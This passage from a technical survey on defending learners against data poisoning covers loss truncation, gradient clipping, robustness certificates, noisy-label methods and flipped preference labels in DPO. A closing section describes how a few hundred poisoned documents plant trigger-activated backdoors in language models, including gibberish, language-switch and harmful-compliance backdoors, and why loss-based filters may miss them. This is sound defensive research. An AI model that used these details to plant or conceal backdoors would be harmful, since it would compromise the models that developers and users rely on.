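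The size of the trusted set also limits precision. With 100 trusted observations of standard deviation 1, the trusted mean has a standard error of 0.1. If the learner's weight is 0.3 above that mean, a filter that rejects every update that looks harmful blocks poison from above but also rejects 38% of clean observations. The learner then follows the trusted data more than the stream. After a real change, it would reject correct examples until someone updated the trusted set.

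Accumulative poisoning is hard to catch with a threshold because each update has little immediate effect. In the clipping test with a threshold of 10, the 1,000 poisoned updates before the trigger lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

### Running several learners

A learner can also limit the effect of short attacks by running copies with different step sizes. Barik and colleagues' method for unbounded weights does this too, but for other reasons. Suppose one copy has a step size of 0.1, another has 0.001, and both clip at 1. Twenty false observations in a row move the fast copy by up to 2 but the slow one by at most 0.02. The slow copy is a safe reference during the attack, and the gap between the two can signal that an attack is happening.

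But a real jump from 0 to 10 produces the same gap. The fast copy comes within 1 of the new value in 90 rounds and the slow one in 9,000, so the system has to choose which estimate to use. If it chooses the copy with the smaller recent errors, false observations will lead it to choose the fast one during an attack. Different step sizes don't help against steady poisoning, because with 10% of the stream poisoned both copies settle at 0.11.

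Sosnin and colleagues describe another approach for fixed datasets, which divides the examples among many models and combines their predictions by vote. If each example is used to train only one of 100 models and a prediction wins by 80 votes to 20, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned examples to overturn it, even if a single poisoned example can completely ruin a model. On a stream, each model would see only 1% of the examples, so it would adapt to changes about a hundred times more slowly.

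### Certificates for adaptive attacks

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack of a stated kind can do, whereas an experiment can show only that particular attacks failed. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for attackers who watch an online learner and choose each poisoned example in response. Each round is poisoned with probability ε, and the attacker can then send any example from a permitted set.

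Let ℓ(w) be the harm done when the weights are w, and let w′ be the weights after the next update. For any function λ of the weights, the long-run average harm is at most the largest possible value of

E λ(w′) + ℓ(w) − λ(w)

over all weights and all permitted poisoned examples. The function λ works like an account of harm stored in the weights. If the harm in a round plus the expected change in λ never exceeds B, the average harm cannot exceed B either, because over many rounds the changes in λ cancel except for the first and last values. The difficulty is finding a λ that gives a small bound.

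In one example, a learner estimates a true value of 0 under the squared loss, with a step size of 0.1. Clean observations have standard deviation 1, 10% of rounds are poisoned, and poisoned observations must lie between −3 and 3. If harm is measured by the squared error, the best λ of the form aw² gives a certificate of 0.23. An attacker who always sends 3 causes an average squared error of 0.18, so the certificate is fairly tight. Without an attack, the average squared error is 0.05. A step size of 0.01 lowers the certificate to 0.11, but no step size can bring it below 0.09, because always sending 3 shifts the learner's average estimate by 0.3.

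Bose and colleagues derive certificates for mean estimation and binary linear classifiers. Their defences add noise to the updates or penalise large weights. They choose the strength of the defence by minimising the expected loss on clean data plus a multiple of the certificate, averaged over sample distributions that resemble those the learner will encounter. ServiceNow's summary of this work, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, describes a test on 50 normal distributions, with the defence tuned on 10 of them. Under attack, the tuned learner estimated the means much more accurately than an undefended one.

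These certificates complement truncation, since a filter or a limit on inputs can enforce the permitted set. To use them, the designer has to solve an optimisation problem and know roughly what the clean data will look like. The guarantee applies to the long-run average when poisoned examples arrive at random, so it does not cover an attacker who can save up hundreds of them and send them together.

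Sosnin and colleagues' method handles ordinary training in which a limited number of examples may be poisoned arbitrarily. At each step, it calculates a range for each weight that contains every value it could have reached under any permitted attack. For example, a learner might have one weight, a step size of 0.1, a clipping threshold of 1 and batches of ten, in which nine observations are 0 and one may be poisoned. If the weight starts at 0, it always stays between −0.11 and 0.11. Clipping keeps this range finite, because without it one poisoned observation could move the weight by any amount.

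For larger models, the calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones, and an overestimate at one step carries over into the next. Sosnin and colleagues obtain tighter ranges with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that is more exact than simple range calculations but generally takes far more computation. A loose range is still valid if it contains every reachable set of weights, but it may be too wide to show that a safe model is safe.

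## Truncated losses in neural networks and language models

Most of the guarantees so far concern linear models or losses without false minima. A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of adjustable weights, which lets it fit complicated patterns but also creates false minima and flat regions. A learner can still truncate each example's loss, but choosing the threshold is harder because the normal size of a loss changes greatly during training.

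### Early and late in training

Image classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. A network with random weights gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every example starts with a loss of about 2.3, whether its label is right or wrong. The starting loss is about 4.6 with 100 classes, and about 11.5 for a language model choosing among 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A cutoff that suits a trained network, such as a loss of 1, would exclude every example at the start, so the network would never learn.

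Gradual truncation can cause a milder version of this problem. The loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p, so examples with improbable labels have little effect on the update. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this loss tolerates randomly chosen false labels up to a fraction 1 − 1/K of the data, where K is the number of classes, or 90% for ten classes. But with 100 classes, p starts at about 0.01 for every example, so the first gradients are about a hundred times smaller than under cross-entropy.

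Late in training the opposite problem arises, because a network that passes over a dataset many times can memorise the false labels, and their losses then become as small as those of clean examples. Truncation works best in between, when the network has learned the general pattern but not the exceptions. An online learner that sees each example once has less opportunity to memorise it, but an attacker can send many similar copies.

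Wider networks may be more vulnerable to poisoned examples. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without truncation. One guarantee covers an attacker who alters the inputs of n examples by a total amount S. It requires S to be at most of order √n and the number of hidden units to be at most of order n/S², ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well separated the classes are. Doubling S therefore cuts the permitted width to a quarter. In the paper's experiments on poisoned data, accuracy on clean test examples first rose with width and then fell.

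Capping an example's pull does not stop memorisation. Under Huber's loss, the earlier one-weight learner settled at 0.34 because clean examples pulled back against the outliers. A large network may have weights that affect only the prediction for the outlier, and clean examples do not pull on those weights. In *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, Werner (2022) argues that one false answer can push a network's weights arbitrarily far under Huber's loss or gradient clipping if training continues indefinitely. The proof considers only the outlier's pull, so its conclusion applies to a network that can fit the outlier separately but not to the one-weight learner.

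### Fixed and moving thresholds in regression networks

Werner also ran a large simulation with six losses: the squared loss, Huber's, Tukey's and three trimmed squared losses, which ignored the 10%, 25% or 50% of examples with the largest errors in each pass over the data. The networks had either two hidden layers of ten units or ten layers of five. Between 10% and 40% of the data was corrupt, with false values centred on 10, 100 or 1000. The corruption affected the answers, whole inputs or scattered individual entries. With other variations, this made 15,552 configurations, each with 100 random datasets.

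Werner reset the threshold for Huber's loss to the median absolute error in every iteration, but kept the cutoff for Tukey's loss at 4.685 throughout. Some networks trained with Tukey's loss stopped after one or two passes because every error exceeded the cutoff, which made every gradient zero.

In half the configurations, Werner first rescaled the answers to lie between 0 and 1. A cutoff of 4.685 is then far too high, since even an error of 1 has a truncation factor of 0.91. The same cutoff was therefore too low for some networks and too high for others. Werner concludes that Tukey's loss is unsuitable for training networks, but the simulation supports this only for a fixed cutoff.

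Huber's loss worked very well on rescaled answers when the hidden units had bounded outputs, and often beat the squared loss even on clean data. Contamination clearly worsened its results when the answers were not rescaled. Trimming 25% or 50% of the examples was competitive in almost every setting, although strong trimming sometimes produced poor models from clean data.

With the squared loss, a good fit to the training data could be misleading. In some settings, deep networks converged more often on corrupted data than on clean data because they fitted the outliers. Test errors with the squared loss were sometimes more than a million times those with the robust losses. The training method for all the networks used only the sign of each coordinate of the average gradient. This itself limits the effect of large outliers, so the losses might rank differently under ordinary gradient descent.

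### Letting large-loss examples back in

Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many clean examples before they memorise false labels. Many methods therefore train only on examples with small losses. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a moving cutoff but regularly suspends it.

Before each pass over the data, their method takes all losses up to the median and computes their mean μ and standard deviation δ. The cutoff is s = μ + 3δ. One version then replaces each loss L with

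log(1 + L + L²/2) if L ≤ s, and log(1 + s + s²/2) if L > s

Below the cutoff, the truncation factor is (1 + L)/(1 + L + L²/2), which is 0.8 at L = 1 and 0.6 at L = 2. Above the cutoff, the transformed loss is constant, so the factor is 0. The logarithm comes from Catoni, who applied it to an error's influence on the estimate. Applying it to the loss itself, as here, truncates more strongly.

At the start of training, when all losses are close to 2.3, this cutoff is also close to 2.3. Large losses can't inflate it as long as they belong to fewer than half the examples. But the rule is stricter than the usual "three sigma" rule, because it measures the spread of only the lower half of the losses. When all labels are correct, it excludes 16% of the examples if the losses follow a normal distribution, and 41% if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

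In every R-th pass, the method uses the logarithm without the cutoff, so large-loss examples return with reduced influence. At a loss of 5, for instance, their influence is multiplied by 0.32. Xia and colleagues bring these examples back because some are correctly labelled but difficult, and even a mislabelled image may help the network learn useful visual features.

The experiments used five datasets with deliberately falsified labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 76.0% when half the labels were replaced at random, while the new method reached 87.0%. When 45% of the labels were moved to the next class in a fixed order, ordinary training reached 61.8% and the new method 86.6%. The next table shows the separate effects of the cutoff and of lifting it when 30% of the labels are false.

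| Version of the loss | Random false labels | Labels moved to the next class | Errors that depend on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm only | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| With a permanent cutoff | 86.4% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| With a cutoff lifted regularly | 89.4% | 90.8% | 89.3% |

Lifting the cutoff also made the method less sensitive to the cutoff's value. With a 20% lower cutoff, the permanent version lost almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while the version that lifted the cutoff remained stable.

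None of these label errors came from an attacker who had adapted to the method. The method also needs the losses of the whole training set before each pass, which an online learner doesn't have. An online version could estimate the cutoff from recent losses and accept, say, one in five large-loss examples at random, but it would then accept about a fifth of the poisoned examples with large losses. Disabling the cutoff on a fixed schedule would be worse, because an attacker could learn the schedule. Xia and colleagues did not test an online version of this kind.

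### Setting the scale from the expected share of clean data

Talak and colleagues' adaptive alternation algorithm needs no separate estimate of spread. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute each example's loss L at the current weights.
2. Choose a scale c and give each example a truncation factor, for instance 1/(1 + L/c)².
3. Take one or more gradient steps with these factors held fixed.

The method sets c so that the average truncation factor equals a chosen number ζ. If each factor represents the probability that an example is clean, the average should match the fraction of clean examples in the data. A user who expects 10% outliers would therefore set ζ to 0.9.

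Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 1. With ζ = 0.9, the rule gives c = 0.85. The nine clean examples get a factor of 0.98 and the outlier gets 0.21, which still leaves it considerable influence. With ζ = 0.8, c falls to 0.16, the clean examples get 0.89 and the outlier gets 0.02. In this case, slightly overestimating the share of outliers works better.

If every loss doubles, c doubles and the factors stay the same, so the network does not stall when all losses are large. The paper restricts c to between 0 and 1, a range that would have to be wider for starting losses of 2.3. But the rule always removes the same total weight, even when all the data are clean. With a hard cutoff instead of a gradual factor, the rule keeps the share ζ of examples with the smallest losses.

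Talak and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best loss on clean data if the weights stay in a region where the disturbance from outliers, after the algorithm reduces it, is limited. This region is larger than the corresponding one for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The proof requires every stationary point of the clean loss to be a global minimum, which excludes much of what makes deep networks difficult. It also requires that no clean example's gradient oppose the average clean gradient, though a rare example's gradient may well do so. The researchers could not derive an explicit limit on the share of outliers.

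Their first experiment, a linear regression, is the closest to online learning because it used one example per update. With 1,000 measurements and up to 90% outliers, the algorithm fluctuated less and converged better than stochastic gradient descent. The outliers averaged zero, however, so gradient descent on the full dataset also found the right answer. The test therefore shows that the algorithm reduces random fluctuation, but gives little evidence of how it handles outliers that all push in one direction.

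The algorithm also beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with random false labels. Another experiment used Nerfacto, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. With 80% of the training pixels corrupted, the version with a hard cutoff produced a recognisable scene, while the standard optimiser produced no usable image.

### What truncation costs rare and difficult examples

A large loss can also mean that an example is correct but unusual. Suppose 5% of the examples come from one group, and the model has one weight that affects only this group. The weight starts at 0 and should be 5. A filter that drops the 10% of examples with the largest errors will drop the whole group every time, so the weight never changes. Overall accuracy may still be high, because it depends mostly on the other 95%.

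Other rules slow learning for the group without stopping it. With a step size of 0.1, the weight comes within 1 of its correct value after 16 examples from the group under the squared loss and after 30 under Huber's loss. A filter that regularly readmits large-loss examples would also let the model learn the weight.

*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives some direct evidence of which examples lose influence when clipping is used with a method that estimates gradients by comparing losses at slightly different weights. With 30% false labels, the clipped model reached a test accuracy of 73.7%, higher than the unclipped model, and clipping affected the falsely labelled examples much more often than the rest. The paper attributes this to clipping reducing the influence of anything hard to fit, including examples whose correct label is inherently ambiguous. The counts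 of clipped examples confirm this for false labels, but it remains a hypothesis for ambiguous examples.

Xia and colleagues gained 3.0 percentage points by lifting the cutoff when 30% of labels were randomly false, so the excluded examples must have contained useful information. This is indirect evidence of the same harm, as are Werner's poor results from strong trimming on clean data. But all these results are for average performance, so the harm to minority groups is inferred from how truncation works, not measured.

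Computing a separate threshold for each known group would protect small groups from comparison with the majority. But an attacker who could assign poisoned examples to a small group could then control its threshold. Trusted examples from each group, if available, would reduce that risk.

### Clipping a batch or clipping each example

Large networks normally train on many examples per update, and routine gradient clipping caps the length of the average gradient of those examples. This limits the size of the step, but a single bad example can still determine its direction.

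Suppose a batch has nine clean gradients of (1, 0) and one poisoned gradient of (0, 1000). Their average is (0.9, 100). The next table compares three ways of using a threshold of 1.

| Rule | Movement in the clean direction | Movement in the poisoned direction |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.9 | 100 |
| Clip the average | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| Clip each gradient, then average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Clipping the average gradient leaves an update of length 1 that comes almost entirely from the poisoned example, and removes 99% of what the clean examples contributed. Clipping each gradient before averaging preserves the clean part and limits the poisoned example to its one-tenth share. This requires the length of every example's gradient, which takes extra computation in a large network. Truncating losses takes less computation, since the learner only has to multiply each example's loss by a number before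 computing the average gradient.

Gradient clipping is a weak defence against false labels, even with one example per batch. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a 2020 result by Menon and colleagues that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to such labels. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) summarises their reason, which is that clipping in a linear model amounts to using a different loss, under which outliers still influence the fit much as they do under Huber's loss.

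Menon and colleagues instead cap the derivative of the loss with respect to the label's predicted probability p. For cross-entropy this derivative has size 1/p. Capping it at τ gives a truncation factor of min(1, τp), which falls towards zero as the label becomes less probable. With τ = 10, a label with probability 0.01 gets a factor of 0.1. A ten-class network starts with p near 0.1, so its initial factor is near 1. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would start with a factor near 0.0001, so it would need a much larger τ or some training with the ordinary loss first.

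### False preferences

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. Let g be the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, multiplied by a constant. The DPO loss for each pair is −log s(g), where s(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and its gradient with respect to g has magnitude s(−g).

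Flipping a pair's label changes the sign of its margin g. A correctly labelled pair with g = 5 has a gradient weight of 0.007, and flipping its label raises the weight to 0.993. The weight approaches its limit of 1 as the model more confidently predicts the opposite label.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO is not redescending, and neither are four of its variants, two of which earlier work had presented as provably robust. The paper's own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's pull by s(g)^γ, where γ is a positive constant. The table omits a normalising term from this loss.

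| Margin g | DPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Fine-tuning normally starts with g = 0 for every pair, because the model has not yet changed. Every pair therefore starts with a moderate influence on the updates, so this redescending loss avoids the stalled start that Tukey's loss can cause.

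The method's main assumption is that a correctly trained model would give flipped labels a negligible probability. This is plausible when one answer is clearly better, but it fails when two answers are almost equally good, because a flipped label then has a margin near 0, where the gradient is large. An attacker could choose such pairs, much as an attacker in regression can choose errors of ordinary size.

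Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find and remove suspected false labels, and report that this improved later training with several methods. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, reportedly contains over 25% inconsistent feedback, some of which may be sincere disagreement. When a model is trained on majority preferences, labels from a person with unusual preferences resemble flipped labels, so a redescending loss could remove that person's influence on training. This is also an inference, based on the fact that the loss uses only the margin, which is the same whether a label is sincere or flipped.

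Another approach limits a pair's influence before training starts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) scores each pair by the distance between the feature vectors of its two answers. It then sets each pair's weight from the ranking of these scores and an assumed limit K on the number of flipped labels. The scores identify the pairs that could move the model furthest, much like the weights for high-leverage inputs in linear regression. They don't distinguish false labels from true ones, because swapping the answers leaves the distance unchanged.

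*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats each preference as a probability that may be somewhat wrong and, instead of truncating the loss, trains against unfavourable values of that probability. The paper argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in human preferences. Such a loss suits doubtful labels in general, whereas truncation depends on the bad ones standing out.

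### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create one. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

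Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

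The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data in experiments with two other backdoors, one that switched a model's output from English to German and one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly.

A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones, as with the rare word in the earlier spam filter. A contamination fraction calculated over the whole dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the attack's effect.

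Whether truncation would have helped depends on the losses of these documents, which are estimated here rather than taken from the study. The random tokens came from a vocabulary of about 200,000, and no model can predict them better than chance. An average document contains about 650 of them, so its total loss is at least about 650 × log 200,000, or 7,900. This is 4.7 per token over the average document length of 1,680 tokens. A trained model's loss on ordinary text is typically between 2 and 3 per token, so these documents would have somewhat higher losses than ordinary text. Their losses would stay higher even after the model had learned the backdoor, because the random tokens would still be unpredictable.

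A poisoned document would not stand out at the start of training, when the loss on every document is above 10 per token. Later, unusual formats, rare languages and damaged text could still have similar losses. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that dropped the 0.1% with the highest losses would drop 260,000 documents, of which at most 250 would be poisoned.

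The German backdoor would be harder to find. A model that knows some German can predict the text fairly well once it has switched to German, so perhaps only the first few tokens after the trigger are surprising. One token with a loss of 10 raises the average loss of a 1,000-token document by 0.01. Truncating each token's loss could reduce the effect of these tokens, but it would also reduce the effect of unexpected names and facts. The harmful answers in the fine-tuning attack were fluent text. Their losses would probably be high at first, because the model had learned to refuse, and fall as it learned the backdoor.

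Gradient clipping would not remove any of these documents either. Even if it halved the effect of each one, an attacker might need only twice as many, or 500.

Signs of poisoning other than the loss can also appear too late. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies how sharply a model's loss curves as its input changes, since a backdoor can produce a peak in this curvature. In a mathematical model of wide networks, the peak vanishes when poisoned examples and triggered inputs look almost the same to the network, but the backdoor remains fully effective. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks became effective at smaller shares of poisoned data than were needed for the peak to appear. Penalising the network's sensitivity to its inputs weakened the backdoors, but stronger penalties always reduced test accuracy.
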